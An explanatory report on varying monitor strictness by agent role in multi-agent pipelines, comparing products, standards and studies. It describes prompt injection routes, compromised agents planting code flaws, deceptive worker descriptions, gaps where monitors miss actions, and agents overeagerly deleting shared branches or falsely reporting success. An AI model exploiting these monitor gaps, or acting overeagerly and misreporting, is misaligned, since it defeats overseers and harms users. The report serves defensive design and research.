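# Assigning different oversight strictness to different roles in agent pipelines

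## What does it mean to oversee agents by role?

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. Developers often connect several agents into an agent pipeline, in which each agent has its own role in a shared task and passes its work to others. Overseeing a pipeline means inspecting what its agents write and do, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The inspector, or monitor, may be a simple program, another language model or a person. Oversight by role means that the rules the monitor applies to each agent depend on that agent's role. For example, the monitor might check every command from the agent that runs code, but only a sample of the output from the agent that writes summaries.

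For example, a software team might ask a pipeline of four agents to upgrade a library, a package of ready-made code that the team's product depends on. The planner splits the request into subtasks and assigns them. The browser searches the web for the release notes and for reports of problems with the new version. The summarizer condenses the browser's notes to about a page and sends it to the planner. The coder follows the planner's instructions to edit the team's files, install the new version and run the tests. The browser, the summarizer and the coder are all workers, meaning agents that carry out subtasks assigned by the planner.

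Published systems have a similar structure. In *Autonoma* (2026), a planner passes its workflows to a supervisor, which assigns tasks to six workers, including a browser, a coder and a reporter. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) divides web research among an orchestrator, several kinds of search agent and a writer, each with its own tools. Several roles may run on the same model. In *Autonoma*, for example, the supervisor and the browser both use GPT-4o. Agents that share a model differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the chain.

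### Four sources of harm

Harm can start with the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply the latest patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

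It can also come from outside, because someone with no access to the pipeline can still write a web page that the pipeline will read. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. Unlike a database, which can keep commands apart from data, a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In the upgrade pipeline, the browser is the agent most exposed to such text, but the text may pass to other agents and look more trustworthy at each step, which is known as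 content laundering.

A third possibility is that one of the agents is working against the team, either because an attacker controls it (a compromised agent) or because it pursues a goal of its own (a misaligned one). Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) simulated the compromised case in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defenses on multi-agent systems. They secretly instructed one coding agent to fix a bug properly while also planting a security hole through edits that look like ordinary work.

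The last category is honest error, which involves no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the monitor in the company's coding tool, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic distinguishes such overeagerness from misunderstanding, but both are honest errors because neither involves ill intent. An agent may also mistakenly report success, in which case the pipeline's planner moves on from a step that failed.

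The distinctions matter because a defense against one source may do nothing about another. When Hagag and colleagues tested web-browsing agents with harmful user requests, a warning in the agents' instructions cut successful attacks on the most vulnerable model from 36% to 7%. Against the compromised coder, a warning lowered the rate only from 72% to 64%, a change within the noise, while a monitor that checked each action lowered it to 12%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. Still, the difference makes sense, because a warning can make an honest agent more careful but has little effect on an agent with secret orders to do the opposite.

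### Attack success and false alarms

Most studies of oversight report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, and false alarms, which are harmless messages or actions that a monitor flags or blocks.

Suppose the team's security staff stage 100 attacks on the upgrade pipeline, and 40 of them end with malicious code in the product, an attack success rate of 40%. The staff add a monitor and repeat the attacks. This time 10 succeed, so the rate falls to 10%. They also run 2,000 harmless actions past the monitor, which blocks 40 of them, a false alarm rate of 2%. If the pipeline performs 20,000 harmless actions in an ordinary week, the monitor will raise about 400 false alarms, and in most weeks there may be no real attack. If the browser performs three quarters of those actions and triggers alarms at the same rate as the other agents, about 300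 of the 400 will concern the browser. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) treats high false alarm rates as impractical because the alarms would overwhelm the more expensive checks that come after the monitor.

Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found 13 evaluations that compute this rate. The evaluations differ in what they count as an attempt or a success, so a 60% rate in one may not mean the same thing as a 60% rate in another. The rate is most useful within a single study, where the researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

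### The settings of strictness

A designer can make oversight stricter in several ways, and can choose differently for each agent. The simplest is to have the monitor inspect a larger share of the agent's actions. In the Anthropic system, file reads and searches go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. A classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow an action, checks all shell commands, web fetches and launches of further agents. This rule depends on the type of action rather than the agent's role. In a pipeline with fixed roles, though, it would have a similar effect to a rule based on role, because the classifier would rarely check the summarizer and would check the coder whenever it ran a command.

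Monitors also differ in how much they see. Hagag and colleagues compared a monitor that judges each action alone with one that also reads everything the agent has produced so far. Both did equally well against the compromised coder. Knowing what the user wanted seems to matter more. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) caught 69 of 80 violations (86%) when it could compare the agent's behaviour with the user's own restrictions on the task. Without that comparison, it caught 37.5%, and its false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 12.5%.

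More context can even hurt. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and strips out the agent's own prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. When the developers put the prose and the tool results back, the classifier did worse on its test set of overeager actions. When they instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A coder in a pipeline takes its instructions from the planner, so a monitor that sees only the coder's conversation lacks the user's original request, which helped most in these tests.

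The designer also sets the alarm threshold. Many monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the threshold is how high that score must be before anything happens. Hagag and colleagues varied the threshold for their per-action monitor, which scored actions from 0 to 1. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, monitored agents running on the much stronger GPT-5.4, on 50 tasks with a compromised coder and the same 50 without one.

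| Score at which the monitor blocks | Attack success rate | False blocks in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 |

The attacks followed fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor would probably do better than any of these rows suggest. The trade-off between catching bad actions and raising false alarms is general. Anthropic softens it by running a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower reasoning check on whatever the filter flags. The second check cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a test set of only 52.

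A monitor that raises an alarm may log it, warn the agent, or block the action. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works after the fact. Over five months it covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. Such a log helps investigators, but it cannot stop the coder from deleting a database. Blocking can, if the check finishes before the action does, but it also makes the monitor's mistakes more harmful, to a degree that depends on what the agent does next. In the *ORBIT* experiments, the monitor at its strictest setting wrongly blocked something in 28% of harmless tasks, yet the agents tried another way and completed about as much work as before. Blocking was more disruptive in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where the monitor could also return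 a verdict of "unknown". When records of the agents' actions were incomplete, blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

Human approval, the remaining setting, may be less strict than many people would assume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the tool approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote, and testers working on somebody else's code had little to lose, but these facts do not so easily explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

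The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Many of those plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous, but the gap suggests that people read a plan more closely than a command, which bears on where in a pipeline to put human review. A pipeline may also make it harder to approve actions sensibly. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that an approval screen can show the first agent's stated purpose while hiding the payment or database change that a later agent makes to achieve it. The paper lists possible threats, compiled with the help of a language model, and does not measure them.

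### Monitoring and permissions

An agent's permissions determine what it is technically able to do, whether or not anyone is watching. If the browser in the upgrade pipeline has no tool for running code, it cannot run code even when hijacked. The patching agent could delete the firewall logs because the company had given it write access to the whole file system. Narrower access would have blocked the insider's request, while a monitor might have blocked it, depending on all the settings above.

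For this reason, David C prioritises fixed limits on what a system can do over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. One rule of thumb in the article is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A browser that reads pages by strangers would then have almost no privileges. Monitoring is still useful, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed tool calls leave traces.

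Authority and oversight are easy to confuse, since designers tend to set both by role. They also interact. Many users of Claude Code had written rules that allowed broad classes of command without a prompt. Anthropic sets the broadest of these rules aside in auto mode because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier. Yang and colleagues treat the placement of authority and the design of oversight as separate features of a system, and ask researchers to state which of them an experiment changes. If a study's designers remove one of the coder's tools and also add a monitor, and the coder then does less harm, the result is weak evidence about the effect of either change.

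### Two opposing intuitions

One view is that the strictest oversight belongs on the roles that can do the most damage. The coder would get more scrutiny than the summarizer, because it can break the product while the summarizer can only write text. Reviewers tire, and inspecting more actions produces more false alarms, so it seems sensible to focus their attention where a mistake would do the most harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners reason this way when they call for human approval before system resets or the deletion of critical records.

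The other view is that a designer should watch all roles equally, because a pipeline is only as secure as its least protected role. Suppose a hostile web page recommends installing a small extra package before the upgrade. The browser copies the advice into its notes, the summarizer turns it into a list of steps, and the planner makes it a subtask. The coder then receives it as an ordinary instruction from the planner, its usual source of instructions. Yang and colleagues describe a route of this kind, from outside content through trusted agents to a privileged coder, and note that each step may look valid on its own. They conclude that "local protection does not imply path closure," meaning that blocking one step does not show that the other routes are shut. The six agencies also lean toward this view when they advise operators to monitor all agent operations, including internal processes.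 This is consistent with their advice on approval, since an operator can log every role alike and still require human approval for only a few actions.

How well the image of the chain fits depends on the source of harm. When one agent can do damage alone, because it is compromised or makes an honest mistake, an unwatched role with dangerous tools is a weak link. But an injected instruction has to pass through the browser, the summarizer, the planner and the coder, so one good check anywhere on that route would stop it. Anthropic relies on this when it hides web pages and files from its classifier. Sending a project's secret keys to an unknown address is wrong whatever prompted it, so the classifier can judge the action without knowing where the idea came from. This works only if the harmful action looks harmful. Installing a malicious package with a plausible name doesn't, and a strict check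 on the coder could easily let it through, while a check on the browser could at least have examined the original page.

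## How do current products and standards vary oversight by role?

Few current products let a developer directly set oversight for each role. Most place checks at a point in the workflow, on a particular tool, or at the edge of a sandbox, which is a restricted area of a computer where an agent can work freely. As a result, some roles get more scrutiny than others, often without anyone having decided that those roles are riskier.

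Four products are documented well enough to compare. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit that developers use to build their own pipelines. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding tools. In both, a main agent acts as the planner and can start workers, which the companies call subagents. The agent in Google's Chrome browser visits websites and acts on them for the user.

| Product | What it checks | What does the checking | What happens on an alarm |
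|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK | The user's request, the final output, and calls to tools the developer chooses | Code or a model that the developer supplies | The run stops, or the tool call fails |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Tasks given to workers, risky actions by any agent, and workers' reports | A classifier | The task or action does not run, but a flagged report arrives with a warning |
| Codex with Auto-review | Requests to act outside the sandbox | A separate reviewer agent | The agent gets a refusal with a reason |
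| Chrome | Every action the planner proposes and every page it reads | A separate model for actions, a classifier for pages | The planner has to think again, or cannot act on the page |

### Checks on the first and last agents

OpenAI calls the checks in its SDK guardrails. An input guardrail examines the user's request, and an output guardrail examines the answer. Developers attach them to individual agents because, as OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains, different agents often need different checks. This allows only limited oversight by role. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is first in the chain, and an output guardrail runs only if its agent produces the final output.

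If the team with the library upgrade builds its pipeline as one chain of handoffs that starts and ends with the planner, an input guardrail on the planner would work as expected. The same guardrail on the coder, meant to screen the planner's instructions, would check nothing. A guardrail on the browser would also check nothing, although the browser is the agent that reads pages written by strangers.

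OpenAI's reason for the rule is that input guardrails are meant for user input. They suit the examples in the documentation, where a customer support agent turns away requests for help with math homework. They do little about a hostile web page, which enters in the middle of the pipeline. Under this rule, the planner gets more checks than the browser because of its position, and neither document presents this as a judgement about risk or reports a test of it.

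Tool guardrails are more useful for varying oversight on purpose. A developer attaches one to a tool, and it runs whenever an agent calls that tool. It can block the call, replace the result or stop the run. OpenAI advises developers who need checks throughout a pipeline to put them next to the tool that causes the side effect. For cybersecurity work, it also recommends checking the caller, the target and the proposed action. Such a check could let the coder agent install a package but block the same request from the browser agent.

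Tool guardrails have a large gap, however. According to OpenAI's documentation as of March 2026, they apply to functions that the developer has written, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and patching files. Arcjet, a vendor comparing its own security product with OpenAI's, notes that handoffs between agents bypass them too. The guardrails would therefore not check a coding agent's use of the built-in shell, the tool that can do the most damage.

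Human approval can fill some of this gap. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When an agent calls that tool, the run pauses until a person or a policy decides, even if the agent is deep inside the pipeline. OpenAI suggests requiring approval for shell commands and file edits.

By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent it protects, so the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail flags a problem. The developer can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish, but this slows the response.

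### Checks when work changes hands

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check a worker at three points, according to Anthropic. The classifier reads the task description before the worker starts. It then applies the same rules to the worker's actions as to the main agent's. When the worker finishes, the classifier reviews what the worker did and its final report before the main agent reads the report.

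Anthropic explains that the first check is needed because the main agent's instructions appear in the worker's conversation as user messages, so anything they request looks fully authorised. If the user requested a library upgrade and the planner also told the coder to change the deployment settings, both would look like user requests in the coder's conversation. When the planner delegates the task, the classifier can still distinguish the planner's addition from what the user requested.

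The final check exists because a worker with a harmless task may read a prompt injection while doing it. This check is weaker than the first, which stops a dangerous task from starting. A flagged report still reaches the main agent, with a security warning at the top. This preserves useful work when the alarm is false, but it leaves the decision to the main agent, which the injected text may have been written to influence. Still, an honest main agent has no reason to ignore the warning, and the classifier checks any risky action it takes next.

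A simpler scan looks for text in the report that imitates Claude Code's own messages or mentions settings that turn off permission checks. It adds a backslash or a marker line but leaves the wording intact. Anthropic says the scan does not determine whether the content is malicious. A header above the report also states that any instructions or approvals in the report carry no authority from the user.

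Claude Code workers that run as "teammates" skip the final review. They exchange messages with the main session instead of returning a single report. The classifier examines each message before delivery, but Anthropic says that by default it allows messages between agents working together in the same session. In an interactive session with teams switched on, a worker that the main agent starts with a name usually launches as a teammate, and Anthropic notes that the main agent may choose a name without asking the user. Two workers with the same role and tools could therefore get different reviews because only one has a name, which is unrelated to risk.

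### Settings for individual roles

Claude Code users can write a file for each worker role that sets the role's instructions, model, tools and permission mode. The permission mode is the closest thing to a strictness setting. In Manual mode, for example, a person approves most file edits, shell commands and network requests.

The main session's mode determines whether the file's setting has any effect. If the main session is in Manual mode, a worker generally runs in the mode its file specifies, although the file cannot switch off permission checks altogether. If the main session is in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the file's setting and runs the worker in auto mode too, according to Anthropic. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so the same rules usually apply to every role.

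Uniform rules do have a security benefit, because role files often come with a project's code and someone could write a lax setting into one. Anthropic ignores the permission mode of roles that come from plugins (add-on packages), citing security. But uniform rules also block stricter settings. A team that wants automatic review for most workers and human approval for the coder cannot get it by putting the coder in Manual mode.

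The team could instead use a hook, a script that runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. A hook in a role's file runs only while that role is active, so the team can add a check for what could go wrong in that role. In one of Anthropic's examples, a worker queries a database, and a script inspects each command and blocks any that would change the data, even though the worker is already instructed to refuse such requests.

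Tool limits also differ by role, but they can restrict an agent less than they appear to. Claude Code's built-in Explore worker searches a codebase without the tools for writing and editing files. Anthropic's sample code reviewer also lacks those two tools, but it can still change files through the shell. Removing the editing tools makes an accidental edit less likely, but it would not stop a hijacked reviewer from changing files.

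Another built-in worker reads web pages for the main agent and answers its questions about them. Anthropic says this worker runs by default on the model that the name "haiku" refers to, and elsewhere describes Haiku as a faster, lower-cost option. The user's rules and hooks for fetching pages still apply. This setup keeps most of the raw page away from the main agent, but it also gives the job most exposed to outsiders to a cheaper model. The documentation doesn't justify that choice on security grounds or include any measurement of how easily a page could hijack the worker.

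Codex gives roles a similar mix of shared and individual settings. Workers inherit the user's sandbox, and a role's file can narrow it. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a team of three read-only agents that explore code, review it and look up documentation. In another example, a browser debugger has write access to the project, and the only restriction on editing the application's code is a line in its instructions. That line may prevent an honest mistake, but an attacker who hijacked the debugger could still use its write access.

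Session-wide choices can also override these limits. When Codex starts a worker, it reapplies any sandbox or approval choices the user has made during the session, even if the role's file has different defaults. A user who turns off approvals to finish one job may therefore loosen the settings for a role that somebody had deliberately restricted.

### Checks at the edge of the sandbox

With Auto-review on, a Codex agent can act inside its sandbox without review. It needs approval to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, and a second agent grants or refuses that approval in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a refused agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code has a comparable limit of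 three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, after which an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer usually sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs. It can therefore trace an idea to its source, but a hostile page could also influence it.

Under auto-review, a worker with a narrow sandbox must ask permission often, so the reviewer sees much of what it attempts. A worker with a broad sandbox seldom has to ask, so giving a role more power reduces the scrutiny it gets. A designer would want the opposite if the most powerful roles needed the closest oversight.

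Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give figures for 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. In the upgrade pipeline, the coder's edits to the product would normally count as sandbox work, so the reviewer would not see a malicious line of code when the coder wrote it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make its request look innocent.

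### A reviewer that does not read the web

Chrome treats the components of its agent differently according to what they read. The planner reads web pages to choose its next action, which exposes it to prompt injection. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that examines each action the planner proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. It vetoes any action that does not serve the user's goal and sends feedback to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

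Another component, also kept away from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but Chrome launched with a simpler version of this limit. A classifier scans each page for injected instructions. The user must confirm certain steps, such as visiting a banking site or signing in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

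The separation protects the critic from direct attack, but the planner still writes the proposal that the critic reads. A hostile page could also steer the planner toward an action that fits the user's goal. If the user wants a T-shirt, buying one from a fraudulent shop might look reasonable in a short description. The site limits and the confirmation before payment could catch this, which is presumably why Google uses several layers.

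Parker says Google attacks the system with automatically generated malicious sites and tracks how often the attacks succeed. The article gives no success rates, so an outsider cannot tell how much the critic contributes.

### What the companies have tested

OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for their reviewers but do not break them down by role. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or external uploads. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered many of the additional misses minor.

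Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no review, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. The difference suggests that the sandbox and reviewer together stopped many of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

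The same test provides much less evidence about Anthropic's classifier. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. The results also allow only a rough comparison between the companies, because the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

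Neither company reports how a worker fares compared with the main agent, or what happens when only one check is removed. Anthropic's reasons for checking both delegation and return are plausible, but it has not published how many attacks either check catches. A developer would have to test whether the return check is worthwhile, or whether teammates are less safe without it.

### Guidance from standards bodies

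The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its list for agents (OWASP, 2025) includes insecure communication between agents, where forged messages can misdirect a whole group, and cascading failures, where a false signal grows as it passes through an automated pipeline. Both kinds of failure can begin or end in several roles, so the list does not rank planners, browsers and coders.

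The same OWASP guidance includes a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. In the upgrade pipeline, the summarizer would have no tools and the coder would have access to one project. The principle supports different permissions for different roles, but it does not settle how closely to watch the coder, which still needs enough access to break the product. OWASP says the risks it lists come from the experience of early adopters, which is a reason to take them seriously but not evidence that least agency prevents them.

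The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects and adjusts controls for one kind of use. NIST has described a use case in which several agents work together toward complex goals "with limited human supervision". In that description, NIST treats the agents as a group and assigns no separate controls to a planner or a worker.

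NIST said it planned to develop the overlays one use case at a time. The outline it circulated for discussion in January (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI and assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-risk systems. In October, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The renaming did not alter earlier documents, so it added no guidance on roles.

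The joint guide from the six cyber security agencies is more concrete, but it calls for human approval based on the action rather than the agent's role. Deleting critical records would need approval whether the coder or the planner tried to do it. To turn that into a rule about roles, a designer would have to work out which agents can delete records, including any that could get another agent to do it.

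## Does risk concentrate in particular roles?

An agent that can delete records, or get another agent to delete them, is dangerous if an attacker captures it, meaning that it starts following the attacker's instructions. How easily an attacker can capture it depends on its exposure, which is how easily an outsider can get content in front of it, and on how often it obeys hostile text it reads. Some roles have high exposure but can do little damage, and others are the reverse. A designer who combines ease of capture and potential damage into a single risk level for each role will have trouble deciding where to put a monitor.

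### Exposure and damage in the upgrade pipeline

The browser has the highest exposure of the four agents in the library upgrade. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browser agent loads could carry malicious instructions. The damage a hijacked browser agent can do depends on its tools. This one searches and reads, so by itself it can do little more than write misleading notes. Many browser agents also fill in forms, click buttons and download files. If one of those is signed in to the user's accounts, it has both high exposure and the ability to do serious damage.

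The summarizer has no tools. It reads only the browser's notes, so hostile text can reach it only if the browser includes it in them. If an attacker took control of the summarizer, it could present the attacker's advice as a finding, or leave out the warning that the new version breaks the payment system. It could also leave out the warning by mistake, and the planner would be just as uninformed.

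The planner reads the user's request, the workers' reports and a short description of what each worker can do. Outsiders seldom write any of these directly, and the planner often has no dangerous tools. But the workers carry out what it assigns, so a compromised planner can in effect use every tool in the pipeline. It may also be able to split a harmful task into parts that each worker would accept.

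The coder can do the most damage directly, because it edits the product, installs packages and runs commands. Although its instructions come from the planner, it is also exposed to text that strangers may have written, because it reads repositories, package documentation and command output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists code repositories and tool responses among the places where injected instructions can arrive.

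The most exposed role and the most powerful one are often different, partly because careful designers separate them, as David C's rule of thumb about privileges requires. Division of labour can also separate them by accident, since a role that searches the web doesn't need the shell that a code-editing role does. But one role can still be both exposed and powerful, such as the browser debugger in OpenAI's Codex example, which reads web pages and can also write to the project.

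### Attacks on a planner and its worker

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how much damage an attacker can do from different positions in a pipeline with one planner and one worker. The planner can read the user's data but cannot change anything, and the worker has all the other tools. The benchmark has 84 ordinary user tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in workplace chat (Slack), 20 in travel booking, and 33 in email, calendar and file management. Its 120 attack tasks are divided equally among harmful actions (such as setting up recurring payments to the attacker), leaks of private data, and attempts to exhaust the system's resources.

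For the injection tests, the researchers left out resource exhaustion and paired each user task with ten harmful actions and ten leaks, which gave 1,680 combinations. They added the attacker's text at one of five points and ran each test three times. Three of the points are messages: the planner's first input, its instructions to the worker, and the worker's report back. The other two are the standing instructions that define each agent's role. The success rates for harmful actions were as follows:

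| Where the attacker's text goes | Small GPT-5 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | 82% | 89% |
| Worker's input | 61% | 85% |
| Worker's output | 76% | 78% |
| Planner's standing instructions | 84% | 85% |
| Worker's standing instructions | 71% | 85% |

With the GPT-5 models, the planner looks like the more valuable target. Dong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted planner distorts the whole breakdown of the task, while a corrupted worker usually spoils only its own part. It fits this explanation that the attack worked better in the worker's output, which the planner reads next, than in the worker's input, which only the worker reads.

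The Gemini results give much less support for a difference between roles. For harmful actions, altering the planner's standing instructions worked as well as altering the worker's, and attacks through the planner's input succeeded only about three percentage points more often than attacks through the worker's. The choice of models may explain why the gap was larger in the GPT-5 system. There, the planner ran on GPT-5-mini and the worker on the smaller GPT-5-nano, so any difference between the roles could partly be a difference between the models. Both Gemini agents ran on the same model, but a gap remained for leaks of private data. Altering the planner's standing instructions succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 63% for the worker's. The researchers also wrote different linking text for each model family to make the attacks read naturally, so the model is not the only difference between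 the GPT-5 and Gemini results.

PEAR also includes a test without injection, in which the user directly asks for something harmful. The same GPT-5 pair complied with 85% of those requests. An attacker who could write to the planner's input therefore did about as well as a malicious user. That makes sense because text in that position looks like part of the user's request.

The experiment gave the attacker access to every position, but in practice some are much harder to reach than others. To change the planner's input, an attacker would need control of whatever passes along the user's request, or a user who pastes in text from elsewhere. The worker's input is an internal message, which an outsider can hardly change without first taking over the planner or breaking into the system that carries the message. The worker's output contains the results of its tools, so anyone who can write an email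 or web page that the worker reads can get some text into that output. Outsiders normally can't change standing instructions, except where a role file comes with somebody else's code. The 82% and the 76% both measure success after the attacker has gained access, and attackers would probably reach the position with the lower rate far more often.

PEAR has only one worker, so it cannot show whether a browser is riskier than a coder. It does offer some evidence about errors that occur without an attacker, since a weak planner reduced the number of completed tasks more than a weak worker did. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as worker, the system completed about 30% of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as worker, it completed about 50%.

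### Misleading the planner about its workers

An outsider may be able to influence the planner without sending it a message during the task. A planner chooses workers by reading their descriptions, and a worker from a public marketplace comes with a description that a stranger wrote. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one dishonest description on a system with a planner and seven workers, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The system answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require several steps and often a mix of web pages, documents and images.

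The researchers changed only the description of a database worker, keeping the accurate account of what it does and adding advice about how to plan. In the most damaging version, the added text portrayed the web worker as unreliable or unsuitable. The web worker's participation rate fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. The test presumably used only 51 tasks, since the success rates are all multiples of 1/51, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

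Other versions wasted resources. A description that praised small subtasks raised the average number of subtasks per task from 2 to 6.3 and the running time from 902 to 1,912 seconds. One that recommended repeated checking more than doubled the amount of text the models processed, and success still fell to 57%. In an example from Yu and colleagues, none of the three altered plans included the database worker. The other workers did the damage by faithfully carrying out the planner's instructions.

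In one attack, the database worker's description presented the more powerful command-line worker as broadly useful. The command-line worker's participation rate then rose from 2% to 13%, and more than half of its subtasks did not match its stated function. The experiment measured failed tasks and extra cost, not stolen data or deleted files. Still, a designer who watches the command-line worker lightly because it is seldom used could be relying on a usage pattern that another worker's description can change.

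The attacks had effects in the same direction on six planner models. In OWL, a different multi-agent system, hiding the web worker reduced the success rate from 69% to 46%. A dishonest description might also be hard to spot, because many descriptions contain more than the worker's function, inputs, outputs and limits. In a sample of 32,000 descriptions from three marketplaces, at least 23% on each marketplace included other material, such as sweeping claims about the worker's abilities.

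A team that writes all its own worker descriptions does not face this attack. For teams that import workers, the researchers built a filter that rewrites each description once, when the worker joins, and removes anything about how the planner or the other workers should behave. With the filter on, success under the attack on the web worker returned to 84.31%. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could copy the filter and write descriptions designed to get past it. Still, the result suggests that a team can protect an important role by filtering the role's inputs, without inspecting all of its actions.

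### When workers ignore a bad plan

A compromised planner is dangerous only if the workers follow its instructions. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a system that directs household robots in a simulated kitchen. A planner divides a job into subtasks, an actor chooses each robot's next move, and a verifier decides which subtasks are complete. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. They inserted hostile text either into the task itself or into a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. They scored each attack by the share of its harmful steps that the robots completed, so their percentages are not comparable with PEAR's.

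When the goal was to break a mug and an egg, attack text was about equally effective in the robot's observations and in its task. The robot completed an average of 63% of the harmful steps when the text was in its observations and 57% when it was in the task. The difference was larger for a longer goal, which was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. The robot completed only 15% of those steps when the text was in its observations, compared with 45% when it was in the task. These averages cover the three styles of attack that the researchers tried on both goals, and each combination of style and position had only five runs.

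Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner. They say the planner reads the task and turns the attack into an ordered plan, while only the actor reads observations. But the paper is inconsistent on this point. Its system diagram shows the planner reading observations too, and in a later experiment the planner turns an injected observation into subtasks. It is safer to conclude that the model gives more weight to text in the task field. The field would still be worth protecting in that case, whichever agent reads it.

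The later experiment complicates the case for the planner's importance. The researchers put hostile text in one robot's observations and gave each robot its own call to the model, so the second robot never saw the text directly. They tried seven wordings aimed at the planner, once each. All seven captured the planner, and in four runs the planner replaced the whole legitimate plan with harmful subtasks. The second robot ignored those subtasks every time and kept putting food in the fridge.

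It could do so because its prompt still contained the original task. The workers in PEAR act on the planner's instructions, which may partly explain why corrupting the planner was so effective there. No experiment has compared the two designs directly, and seven single runs with an old, small model are weak evidence. The protection also failed in one of five runs with another wording, which presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food from contamination and so made it look like part of the job. In that run, the second robot finished its own work and then broke the egg.

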